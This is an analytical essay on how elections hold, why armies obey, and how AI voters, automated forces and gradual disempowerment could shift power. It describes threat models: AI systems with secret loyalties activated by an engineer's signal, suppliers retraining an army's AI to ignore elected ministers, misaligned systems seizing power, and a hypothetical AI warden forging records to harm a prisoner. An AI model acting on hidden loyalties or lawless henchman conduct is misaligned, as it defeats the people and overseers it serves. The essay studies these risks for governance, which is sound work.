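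Armies do not usually remove elected governments in established democracies, and it is not obvious why. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), treats democracy simply as a system in which competitive elections choose the rulers. He asks why anyone obeys the result, and begins by replacing the election with a coin toss. The winners take the larger share of what the state distributes and must toss the coin again at the end of their term. The losers could rebel at once, but they will stay peaceful if they have a good enough chance of winning later and the prize is large enough. The winners will give up office if holding on to it would provoke a fight that left them worse off than leaving.

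As an invented example, suppose that the winner of each election takes 0.7 of a unit in that round and leaves 0.3 for the loser, and that everyone values each round at nine-tenths of the one before. Today's loser can expect 4.8 units in total if both sides are equally likely to win every future election, but only 3 if the loser will never win one. Suppose also that rebels lose 2 units by fighting and that whoever wins the fight takes 0.7 in every round from then on. A rebel who wins the fight with probability r expects 7r + 3(1 − r) − 2, or 1 + 4r. Rebellion is therefore worthwhile only if r is above 0.95 when both sides are equally likely to win elections, but this threshold falls to 0.5 when the loser can never win one.

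A group that has become a persistent minority has much less reason to obey, and whether it rebels depends on how likely it is to win a fight. Many indigenous Fijian politicians thought that losing one election would lead to their permanent exclusion from power. They may have been wrong, since the coalition's majority was four seats and Fijian voters had begun to divide by class. But they had the army on their side, so they were almost certain to win a fight.

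Real elections also provide information that a coin toss does not. Przeworski describes voting as "flexing muscles". If everyone is equally strong and equally armed, a count of votes is roughly a forecast of who would win a war, so a party that loses the vote learns that it would probably lose the fight as well. He traces the idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet, who thought that societies had adopted majority rule to give authority to those who already had the most force.

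Przeworski concedes that votes stop predicting who would win a fight once war becomes professional and technical, because a small trained army can then defeat a majority. Votes still show who might resist and over what. Fiji's vote split almost evenly, but one side made up more than nine-tenths of the army. Egypt's vote was also close, but what the generals wanted mattered more than the number of people on each side. Przeworski calls it a miracle that "people who have guns obey those without them", and notes that this depends on conditions. Up to the 1990s, no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, and less likely to fall when the head of government changed fairly often.

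### Why soldiers usually obey

Przeworski explains why political rivals comply, but soldiers also have interests of their own. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, describes the problem as how to have an army strong enough to do anything civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. His book *Armed Servants* (2003) applies a model that economists use for employers and employees, with civilians as principals and soldiers as their agents. Soldiers "work" when they do what civilians want and "shirk" when they pursue something else, however energetically. An army can shirk by exaggerating the cost of a mission it dislikes, and Feaver calls a coup the ultimate form of shirking.

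*Agency Theory*, a paper on whether the model suits African states, explains how soldiers decide whether to obey civilians. They weigh how far their aims differ from the civilians', how likely the civilians are to notice disobedience, and whether they would be punished. Civilians can monitor an army through audits, inquiries, journalists and rival services, and punish it by cutting budgets or by dismissing or prosecuting officers. They can also reward obedience by supervising less closely.

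Morsi tried several of these methods. He dismissed generals, which worked while other generals were ready to take their jobs. He then accepted a constitution that kept the army's accounts from parliament, which rewarded the officers but gave up one of the best ways of monitoring them. When the army did not enforce his curfew, it was shirking in Feaver's ordinary sense, and officers learned that they would face little punishment for disobeying. Bavadra never had time to punish or reward anybody. Soldiers learned from his coalition's demand for balanced recruitment that their aims differed from his, and he did not yet have any means of controlling them.

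Feaver limits his theory to countries where the army already sees itself as the civilians' agent, because an army can usually refuse to be punished. *Agency Theory* rejects this limit and argues that outsiders can punish the army. For example, southern African states intervened in Lesotho in 1998 over a suspected coup, and the African Union acted against Mauritania after a coup there in 2005, though the paper admits that this did not reverse the coup. The African Union also suspended Egypt in 2013 but readmitted it the next year, with Sisi in power. Outside punishment may deter some plotters, but on this evidence Feaver's limit looks sound.

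Soldiers may also stay loyal because they would still have to fight the state's enemies after seizing power. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) includes those enemies in its model and disputes the belief that an army strong enough to protect a state must also endanger it. This reason for loyalty was weak in Fiji, which faced no serious invader.

### Votes without soldiers

Copying AIs adds votes but no soldiers, so the result of an election with AI voters could be badly misleading about which side has more force. In the earlier example, 20 million of 100 million humans and 95 per cent of 67 million AIs back the winning side. The two sides have almost equal numbers of votes, but the losing side has four times as many humans. If soldiers held the same views as other humans, most of them would be on the losing side, as they were in Fiji.

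A human army might therefore refuse to serve the new government. Its motive would be strongest if the AIs always voted alike and kept multiplying, because the human majority could then expect never to govern again. Such a government would also have two of the features Przeworski found in fragile democracies: a legislative majority above two-thirds and leaders who never lose office. With the figures above, its opponents would gain from fighting if they thought they had a better than even chance of winning.

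But refusal is far from certain. The countries that enfranchise AI systems may well be rich, and armies in rich democracies have long obeyed governments that many soldiers voted against. Officers also worry about pay, trials and civil war. An AI-backed government could leave the losers a larger share, as Przeworski expects incumbents to do when rebellion is a real threat. If the winners in the example left 0.5 in each round, the losers could expect 5 units from peace, and even certain victory in a fight would leave them no better off. A human army could thus restrain an AI majority without moving against it. The restraint would weaken as machines replaced soldiers, and whom those machines would obey is a separate question.

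If the army did refuse, it would be staging a coup against a lawful government and overriding the 20 million humans, as well as the AIs, who had voted for it. In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, Przeworski makes the freedom to choose and remove governments the test of a democracy, and soldiers who cancel an election result take that freedom away. The officers could reply that the AI bloc had already taken it from humans. Whether they would be right depends on who belongs to the demos, the people entitled to vote, and soldiers are badly placed to decide that.

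An army that has set aside one election may later set aside another for different reasons. Fiji's army overthrew an elected government in 1987, supposedly to protect indigenous Fijians. In 2006 it overthrew another, whose supporters were mostly indigenous Fijians. Egyptians who cheered the army's takeover in July 2013 lost the right to protest without police permission before the end of that year. Relying on the army to undo an AI election victory would expose human majorities to the same danger. A parliament that refused AI systems the vote, or limited the votes of copies, would not need soldiers to undo the result.

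## Whom automated armies and offices would obey after an election

Soldiers could turn on the elected governments of Fiji and Egypt because they had loyalties of their own. An AI system that flies a drone or pays a pension has the dispositions its developers trained into it, as far as their methods work. Once such systems do the work of the state, whether the state obeys an election result depends less on what soldiers and clerks think and more on who designs, instructs and updates them.

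### What AI does for the state in 2026

No state has handed its army or civil service over to AI, but the United States is moving quickly to adopt AI in its military. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June the president directed the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI. By then the military had revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the new text describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. It also includes the possibility that the speed of war will one day require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does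 not select or strike targets on its own.

The rules on human judgment are loose. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same report, adds that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The existing policy, Directive 3000.09, did not ban weapons that choose their own targets, but it required reviews to check that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force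 under human authority, which would bind the military only if Congress kept it in the final law.

Rules on keeping a human "in the loop" govern whether a person approves an attack, but they set no minimum number of people. If one officer supervises 1,000 drones that each do the work of a soldier, a human is still in the loop, but only one person could refuse an order, instead of 1,000.

For the civil service, there is more evidence of ambitions to automate than of results. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) cites a US official who said in February 2025 that the "end goal" of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team Elon Musk led, was to replace the human workforce with machines. It also cites British plans for AI to take over some of civil servants' work. Automation of public payments is further along, because ordinary software already moves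 most of the money and a fairly small staff runs it.

### Why a coup has needed people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that would-be rulers have been held back by their need for soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their jobs, a small group could take over without them. The paper describes three main dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of to the institution it serves. Developers could build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect. And a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or develop weapons.

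O'Keefe and colleagues make a similar argument about an elected head of state who wants to become a dictator. He needs the military, the police and the bureaucracy, whose members may not cooperate. Workers outside the government can also make a coup less profitable by resisting it. A diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce is therefore a safeguard, and obedient AI systems would weaken it.

Human soldiers and officials can refuse orders, but this safeguard has often failed. German officials carried out emergency decrees in 1933, and human soldiers have carried out most of the coups in history. Automation would remove disloyal officers along with conscientious ones. Whether the public gained would depend on who commanded the machines and what limits their designers had built in.

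A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* added that a human plotter might not keep power. To seize it, he would have to trust his AI systems, and he could hardly use humans to keep them in check. If the systems were misaligned, he would have made it easy for them to take power.

Automated forces would also change the bargain between winners and losers that Przeworski describes. In the earlier example, permanent losers who received 0.3 of a unit in each round had reason to fight if their chance of winning was above one half. If the winners left them nothing, peace would be worth 0 to the losers and fighting would be worth 7r − 2, where r is their chance of winning, so they would gain by fighting if r were above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If AI forces pushed the chance below that, the winners could take everything without giving the losers a reason to rebel, and a human army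 could no longer restrain the AI-backed government.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders. An AI agent is software that can carry out tasks on a computer for a person or body, called its principal. They distinguish two kinds of loyal agent. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal, and holds back only when the principal might get into trouble. A law-following AI is also loyal, but it won't break the law, either by obeying an illegal order or by using illegal means to carry out a lawful one.

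The case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest when they work for governments. Fear of prison restrains human officials at least a little, but AI henchmen have no such fear. Lawsuits may not help either. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an AI prison warden that forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, permanently damaging his sight. Under the main US civil rights statute, the prisoner could sue a human warden but not the AI, because it is not a "person" under that statute. In some states he could not sue the state either. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to deploy only agents that have been shown in advance to follow the law, and they suggest that courts could set aside regulations that AI henchmen issue.

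The proposal would impose legal duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, so an AI soldier could have a duty to obey the constitution without having a vote. Some participants at a conference on the idea doubted that duties could work without any rights. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, accept that a fair hearing might require some rights, such as a right to counsel or appeal, though far fewer than most legal persons have.

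It is also unclear whether anyone can reliably build agents that obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training techniques often fail and that these techniques provide no strong guarantee that advanced agents will behave as intended. Even agents that reason well about the law will face questions on which lawyers disagree.

For those questions, O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an agent rely on its own reading of the law, but worry that it might reach radical conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, without counting on bribed judges or a presidential pardon. But many rules that bind the executive never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open whether an agent could refuse to follow the president's interpretation of the law, which normally binds the executive branch.

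Germany in 1933 shows how much it matters whom automated police obey. Police that followed the law would probably have refused to hold elected deputies, whom the constitution protected from arrest. The Reichstag Fire Decree would have been harder for them, because it was lawful in form and they would have had to judge how far it let them act against a whole party. Once the Enabling Act passed, police that checked only whether laws were valid would have enforced most of what the cabinet enacted.

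### The same soldiers under an elected AI government

O'Keefe and colleagues are concerned with human rulers, so applying their proposal to a government that AI votes had put in office is an inference. The result is uncomfortable, because forces built to obey lawful commands would refuse to overthrow an elected government and, for the same reason, would serve an AI-backed one that had won lawfully.

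| Order | Human soldiers | AI loyal to whoever commands it | Law-following AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A general orders the arrest of the elected cabinet | May obey, refuse or split | Obeys the general | Refuses |
| A president who has lost an election orders the army to keep him in office | May obey, refuse or split | Obeys the president | Refuses |
| An AI-backed government that won lawfully orders the army to enforce its statutes | Probably obey, but might not | Obeys if the government controls it | Obeys |
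| The same government lawfully changes the constitution to stay in power | May refuse | Obeys if the government controls it | Obeys, unless the constitution forbids the change |

The first two rows show the reason to want law-following forces. The last two show the drawback for anyone who hoped that soldiers would stop an AI majority. This drawback matters only if relying on soldiers was a good idea, and the record of armies that cancel elections suggests that it was not.

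Law-following AI, as O'Keefe and colleagues define it, would not necessarily resist a coup, because it declines to act illegally itself but has no general duty to stop others. If a rebel unit captured the cabinet before anyone could issue an order, the rest of the army might lawfully do nothing. A state that wanted its automated forces to defend the government would need standing instructions for that situation, and those instructions would be dangerous, since whoever could trigger them could send the army into the capital.

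The requirement that AI follow the law would also last only as long as the law that imposed it. If that law were an ordinary statute, an AI-backed majority could repeal it, obtain new agents loyal to the governing party, and have the law-following agents install them. Every step could be lawful, so the old agents would have no legal reason to refuse. In a country like Britain, where Parliament can change any law by simple majority, they would have no higher law to appeal to.

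O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a developer's ethical values as a limit on AI because they think law has more legitimacy in a republic, where elected legislators pass it and independent courts can review it. This argument assumes that the voters are human. If AI voters elected most of the legislators, humans who doubted that AIs should have the vote would also doubt the legitimacy of the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the related problem that AI agents may produce and enforce law as well as be subject to it. A rule that AI must follow the law restrains AI much less when AI systems also write the law.

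One possible answer is for military AI to stay out of real constitutional crises and leave them to the human military. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion along these lines from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. A dispute over whether millions of AI votes were valid might well count as such a crisis. But this approach would leave the decision to human soldiers, most of whom would be on the losing side in the earlier example. It would also fail if no sizable human military remained.

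AI soldiers and AI voters might be copies of the same system. They would then have the same goals, and a constraint to follow the law would matter most when their side lost an election. An army of copies would be more uniform than Fiji's, which was drawn almost entirely from one of the country's communities. A state could reduce the danger by buying its military AI from developers whose systems had no vote.

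### The Treasury payments dispute of 2025

Winning an election gives a government legal authority over the budget, but somebody else may have operational control, the practical ability to send, stop or redirect money. In the United States, Congress decides what money is for, an agency certifies that a payment is due, and a Treasury bureau sends it. The bureau makes nearly 90% of federal payments, more than $5 trillion in 2024. It has little say in who should be paid, but anyone who controls its computers could stop almost any of those payments.

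Early in 2025, people working with DOGE sought access to the Treasury's payment systems. David Lebryk, the department's most senior career official, resisted, reportedly arguing that it had no legal authority to stop a payment that an agency had certified. By the end of January he had announced his retirement, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, approved the access.

The administration's defenders replied that the president's appointees were entitled to inspect the systems of a department they ran and to look for fraud. Critics feared that the team would expose private data or block spending that Congress had ordered. The Treasury told Congress that the access was read-only. Its officials later told a court that they had mistakenly given one team member the ability to change data in a payment system for a short time, and had found no sign that he used it. Nineteen states sued, and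 a federal judge in New York restricted access on 8 February, after the team had already gained access. The court relaxed the restrictions over the following months.

The dispute is only a partial guide, because it involved no AI voters and the president had won his election under the usual rules. It does show that one person's refusal may not last long when his superiors can replace him. It also shows that a computer's actual settings can differ from a legal limit on access (read-only) for some time before anyone notices.

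Suppose an AI-backed government takes office and law-following AI runs the payments. The system would send pensions as the law required, even if a minister wanted to divert the money or a hostile official wanted to withhold it. It would have agreed with Lebryk if his reading of the law was right. But if the Treasury secretary read the law differently, the system would have to choose between his interpretation and its own forecast of how the courts would rule. Every payment in the country might depend on that choice, whereas a human bureau would at least contain people who disagreed.

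An automated office would carry out a new budget as reliably as the old one. If the new majority lawfully cut human pensions to pay for data centres, there would be no clerks to delay the cuts.

### Control of weights and updates

The opposite danger is that the winners of an election may not control the state's machines. Whoever holds an AI system's weights can retrain it, whoever sends out its updates can change how thousands of copies behave overnight, and whoever runs the data centre can switch them off. A supplier may therefore be able to stop an automated army from following the orders of a minister who has the lawful right to command it.

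An AI system's secret loyalty could stay hidden until after an election. An army's systems might pass every test of obedience to the law, yet behave differently when they receive a signal known only to a few engineers. Human conspirators have to recruit accomplices who may talk, but altering one set of weights could make every copy of a system disloyal at once.

Some of the methods O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for enforcing lawful behaviour would create new points of control. They consider chips that would run only AI agents certified as law-following, and compare them with the hardware that lets Apple decide which apps an iPhone can install. Such chips could keep AI agents that would follow illegal orders out of the army. They could also let the certifying body disable the army by withdrawing its approval, so who sat on that body might matter more than who was defence minister. O'Keefe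 and colleagues see a similar risk in courts, where a single judge could change how every law-following AI interprets the law at once. They suggest that panels of judges drawn at random from around the country should hear such cases first.

Control of this kind could work for or against an AI government. A company whose engineers opposed an election result could stage a coup by updating the army's AI to ignore the new ministers. But the European Union's Code of Practice counts a company's ability to modify or shut down its model as having control of AI. A government that protected itself by removing this ability would, by that definition, have moved closer to a loss of control.

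If the same company also held the weights of the AI voters, it could retrain the voters before the election and the soldiers afterwards, so it would not need to override the result. The AI majority would then be mostly nominal, and a few humans would govern through it. Fifty million copies would be no more independent than the 55 newcomers who voted together in Antelope, and probably less.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, among other measures, that governments avoid depending on one AI project and that independent auditors look for secret loyalties. Suppose three companies each supplied a third of the army's AI. No company could control the whole force, but one company's third might still win if the other two-thirds waited for lawful orders that never came.

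If parliament, a court and the military all had to approve every update, secret changes would be harder to make. Urgent repairs would also take longer, and each of the three would gain a veto over the army. AIs could later gain control of all three approvals by winning a majority in parliament and then appointing judges and commanders. Winning an election would not give that majority control of weights held by a private company, so it would have to buy or seize them, perhaps using police whose AI came from the same company.

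## Gradual disempowerment, in which humans keep the vote but lose influence

An AI majority could win an election without controlling the state's machines. Human voters could also lose control, even if no AI system ever voted. They would go on electing human politicians while the decisions that shaped their lives moved to AI systems and the organisations that run them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence step by step as AI replaces their work in the economy, culture and the state. In this account, that could happen without anyone planning it and without a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

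### Why governments need people

People influence their government openly, mainly through elections, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the state's dependence on its people, though less visible, matters more. A state needs people's taxes, their work in its offices and their service in the army and police, all of which they can withhold. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence made states more responsive. A state that needed skilled workers had reason to build schools, and one that needed willing soldiers had reason to extend political rights.

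AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens. If AI systems did most of the work, the companies that ran them would pay most of the tax. Automated forces would have no soldiers who might refuse an order. AI systems that drafted and interpreted laws would leave less room for human judgment, and might make the law too complicated for anyone to follow without AI help. Governments would welcome many of these changes because they could cut costs, reduce corruption and provide an advantage over rival states.

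The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and people who pay little tax are less involved in politics. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He suggested Saudi Arabia as a parallel, where relatives of the many princes hold comfortable make-work jobs but have little political freedom.

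Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) overstate the rentier argument when they apply it to AI in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Oil states can make their citizens comfortable while giving them little say in government, which is the more relevant warning for a rich country with AI.

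Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in rich countries are another. They do little paid work and no military service, yet governments treat them well, partly because so many of them vote. A defender of the argument could reply that Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and that younger voters support pensions because they expect to grow old. Neither would hold if hardly anybody worked. Even so, the examples suggest that income from AI would make it easier for an established democracy to neglect its citizens but would not bring the democracy down.

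Irwin and colleagues also show how quickly the tax base could shrink. They cite a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of national income that a government can raise by taxing labour:

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to tax. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US income for over a century, so α is about 0.4. If ε is 0.5 (chosen for illustration), the ceiling is 46 per cent of national income. If AI raised α to 0.9, the ceiling would fall to under 10 per cent.

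Their remedy is a token tax, a percentage added to what final customers pay for AI output, which companies bill in word fragments called tokens. They want governments to pass it while governments still have an incentive to. The tax could replace the lost money, but it would not necessarily make governments depend on citizens again. Revenue would depend on people's spending, but if their income came mostly from state benefits, the state would just be taxing back part of what it had paid out.

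### How the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, culture and the state can spread a problem as easily as contain it. An elected government might step in if wages collapsed, but an industry can also use its money to influence governments and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

Companies might replace workers with AI because their competitors do. The companies that profit most would then lobby for lighter rules and present the change as progress. People would get more of their news, advice and companionship from AI systems, which would shift their view of what is normal and make organising against the change harder. The government, which would rely on those companies' taxes and fear falling behind other countries, would automate its own offices. This would bring the companies more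 money and influence, and the cycle would continue.

Attempts to break the cycle could backfire. A universal basic income would replace lost wages, but it would make people dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people with no other income might become something like full-time activists, since lobbying for higher payments would be their only way to get ahead. Politics would become so unstable that governments would have reason to weaken their citizens' control.

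He also expects voters to keep asking for protection without getting it. Every politician would promise to keep humans in charge, but none would have a workable way to slow automation. Voters would vote out one government after another and see little change. Such a system would pass Schmitt's test, since every party would have an equal chance of winning office, but winning office would matter less.

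*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how humans could lose influence inside a government. AI systems that select information to hold attention would push visible emergencies ahead of slow problems such as a weakening financial system. Money and experts would go to the emergencies, and the offices responsible for prevention would empty. Eventually officials would approve the AI's recommendations because few of them could still judge them. The systems would also keep applying the values their designers gave them, even after the public's values had changed.

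In Sahoo's simulation, this process becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if governments give people ways to contest decisions and guarantee some attention to high-impact problems. The simulation assumes the mechanisms it illustrates, so it can show that they would reinforce each other but not how fast any real government would lose its expertise.

Sahoo concludes that the state should accept some inefficiency. He proposes prevention budgets that only a supermajority could change, and a rule that people must deliberate on the most important decisions even if AI would decide faster. The protected budgets would work like Hungary's cardinal laws after 2010. They would protect long-term work from short-term panic, but also insulate the officials already in charge of it from the next elected government.

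### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual account leaves out politics. He says Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as if it moved under its own momentum while people looked on. Their account includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. As examples of resistance, he points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, the farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. He expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. He also doubts that everyone would lose influence in the same way, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

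The charge that Kulveit and colleagues ignore resistance is partly unfair. They discuss taxes on AI, limits on its autonomy and stronger democratic procedures, and explain why each might fail. They also briefly consider protest, and suggest that police equipped with AI might stop it before it had any effect. But Jedlička is right that they say little about parties, unions and movements, through which people usually respond to a threat to their livelihood.

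His examples also show the limits of resistance. The Luddites did not stop the looms, and he concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The American film and television writers who struck in 2023 won rules on the use of AI, but they could do so because the studios still needed writers. A strike works by withholding something valuable, which people can't do once AI has replaced their work, so resistance is most likely to succeed early.

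Kulveit and colleagues point out that competition between countries could make even early resistance fail. A country that limited AI to protect its people's influence might grow more slowly than one that did not. The most powerful states could then be those whose people had the least say. This pressure would remain despite the differences between political systems that Jedlička gives as a reason to doubt a single global outcome, so the limits would need international agreement.

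Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, also objected that if people had AI advisers loyal to them, the advisers would warn them and tell them how to vote. Duvenaud called this the biggest reason for hope, but pointed out that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as before the First World War. He also doubted that governments would let citizens have AI that was good at organising protests against them. Governments have not yet settled this, so voters could still demand a right to such AI while their votes carry weight.

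### The two routes compared

The gradual and electoral routes could leave humans in a similar position, but they differ in how they get there.

| | Electoral takeover by AI voters | Gradual disempowerment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds formal authority | A government that owes its majority to AI votes | Human politicians whom humans elected |
| Is there a date on which power passes? | Yes: the day the new government takes office | No |
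| How visible is it? | Everyone can see the result, though not whether it is permanent | Each step can look like a better service |
| Did anyone consent? | Legislators or judges gave AI the vote; many humans may have objected | People or officials chose each step, but nobody chose the total |
| Must AI be misaligned? | No, though the worst outcomes need AI voters who care little about humans | No; every system may do what its owner asks |
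| How could humans reverse it? | Win over AI voters or change the franchise; a lasting AI majority could block both | Vote to take decisions back, if the state still has the people and skills to carry this out |

Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea of misalignment to societies as well as AI systems, and call an economy or a state misaligned if it fails to give people what they want. On their account, perfectly obedient AI could still leave people with a misaligned state, because companies and governments would use it to pursue profit and power. Safer AI models would therefore not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

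Consent is harder to judge in the gradual case. Patients who prefer an AI doctor and ministers who prefer AI advice have made real choices, and it would be condescending to call all of them mistakes. But choosing an AI adviser is not agreeing that no human should be able to overrule it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation is not disempowerment while people can still challenge decisions, replace the system and change its aims. They also argue that evidence of lost influence does not show that the loss is permanent. Showing that requires a separate argument that no realistic way back remains.

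*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority, and that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal definition. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), but they stress that the scale is uncalibrated and does not specify who has the influence. A country where a few executives made every decision could therefore score well.

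Other papers measure something narrower. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a person's power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, so that an AI system could be designed to preserve it. It does not investigate people's ability to affect one another's power, which voting gives them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI assistants and found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that involved the users' values, and users apparently following them word for word. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time, for reasons that remain unclear. These findings concern individuals and do not show whether voters are losing influence over governments.

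For governments, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of laws, AI's influence on policy and security forces, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes. The last seems most useful. If a new government with a clear mandate repeatedly failed to change the policies it had campaigned against, and officials kept citing the AI's advice, that would be a warning sign but not proof, since elected governments broke promises long before AI.

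### How the routes could combine

Humans could delegate government work to AI systems before those systems get the vote, which would make it easier for a government later elected by AI voters to take power. Human officials and soldiers might refuse to obey a government that most humans had voted against, but few of them would be left if AI systems already ran the ministries and guarded the capital.

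Delegation could also lead to AI systems getting the vote. If states extended political rights to people because they needed those people's work and money, a state that depended on the output of AI systems would have a similar reason to satisfy those systems or their owners. AI systems, unlike oil, might ask for representation. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that it would be very unstable for the most productive beings in a society to remain without legal personhood for ever. He also imagined that people might condemn special protection for humans as "speciesist", and that campaigning for it might even be banned. Owners might also want their systems to have the vote, whether or not the systems wanted it.

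A side would need fewer AI votes to win if AI also persuaded humans to support it. In the earlier example, if AI advisers and news services raised the side's human support from 20 to 40 per cent, it would need 22 million AI votes instead of 67 million. Above 50 per cent, it would need none. A company that could shape people's beliefs might therefore find it cheaper to persuade humans than to copy AI voters.

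AI votes might only formalize a loss of human influence that had already happened. Suppose AI systems have written the budget for ten years when parliament gives them the vote, and the first AI-backed government passes a budget much like the previous one. Historians might date the takeover to that election, although humans had stopped making the main decisions long before. The election would still matter, because until then a united human electorate could lawfully have ordered the government to take budgeting back from the AI systems. Once a fully united AI bloc outnumbered the human voters, it could outvote even a unanimous human electorate.

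AI voters could also win power first, while humans still did much of the state's work. Their government could then automate that work through ordinary legislation, and changes that might have taken decades could happen within one parliamentary term.

Duvenaud thinks people will most likely lose influence slowly until machines make up much of the military, after which someone will take power quickly, perhaps in a coup. An AI election victory could be a lawful version of that last step. The first signs of an electoral takeover might therefore appear in the staffing of ministries and armies, well before anyone proposed giving AI the vote.

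### What a human-only vote would protect

Restricting the vote to humans would prevent an AI majority, but it would do little about the slower loss of human influence. If voters relied on AI for news and advice, it might steer their votes toward its own goals or those of the company that trained it. Voters might also choose freely but elect politicians who simply adopted an AI system's recommendations. In both cases, a human-only vote might falsely reassure people that humans were still in control.

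The vote would still be worth something, because it is one of the few forms of influence that do not depend on being useful. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's. A human electorate could also change its mind after years of delegation and would have the legal right to act on this, but Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions suggest that it would need more than that right. If a party won an election after promising to put people back in charge of pensions, it would have to find staff who understand the payment system and a supplier that will hand over the records. If the supplier refused, the police and army would have to enforce the party's laws.

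A state could keep enough trained officials to run essential services by hand for a time, require suppliers to give up data and control on demand, and test the handover regularly, as hospitals test their backup generators. It would pay for staff and drills that looked unnecessary in a normal year, the kind of inefficiency Sahoo recommends. Human voters would be wise to demand laws requiring these measures while the state still needs their taxes and labour, because a government that no longer needed them would have less reason to pass such laws.

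## Party bans and unamendable clauses in Germany's Basic Law

A later majority can repeal the laws that human voters win while the state still needs those voters. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, has the best-developed answer to this problem. Its drafters remembered that the Weimar parliament had voted away its own powers, so they let a court ban parties that want to abolish democracy and barred any majority from changing a few principles. Jurists call this approach militant democracy, meaning that a democracy restricts parties or movements that would use its freedoms to abolish it.

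### Loewenstein against Kelsen

Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who emigrated to the United States after Hitler came to power, gave the idea its name in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937). He argued that fascism was a technique for winning power more than a set of ideas. Fascist parties used free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament to discredit the state, and then took it over. Democracies helped them, he wrote, by treating them as ordinary competitors. After surveying the laws that other European states had passed against private armies, political uniforms and subversive parties, he concluded that democracies should defend themselves with such laws, even if this meant temporarily restricting basic rights.

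Hans Kelsen, who helped draft Austria's 1920 constitution, took the opposite view in *Verteidigung der Demokratie* ("Defence of Democracy") in 1932. He held that a democracy that maintains itself against the will of the majority, perhaps by force, is no longer a democracy, because the people cannot rule against the people. He wrote that democrats should stay true to their flag even when the ship is sinking, and hope that the ideal of freedom will revive. The Nazis removed him from his post at the University of Cologne the next year.

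Kelsen's argument is strong against a government that cancels an election because it expects to lose. It is weaker when a majority votes to end elections, because obeying that majority stops later majorities from voting. It also didn't quite fit Germany, where the Nazis never won a majority in a free election.

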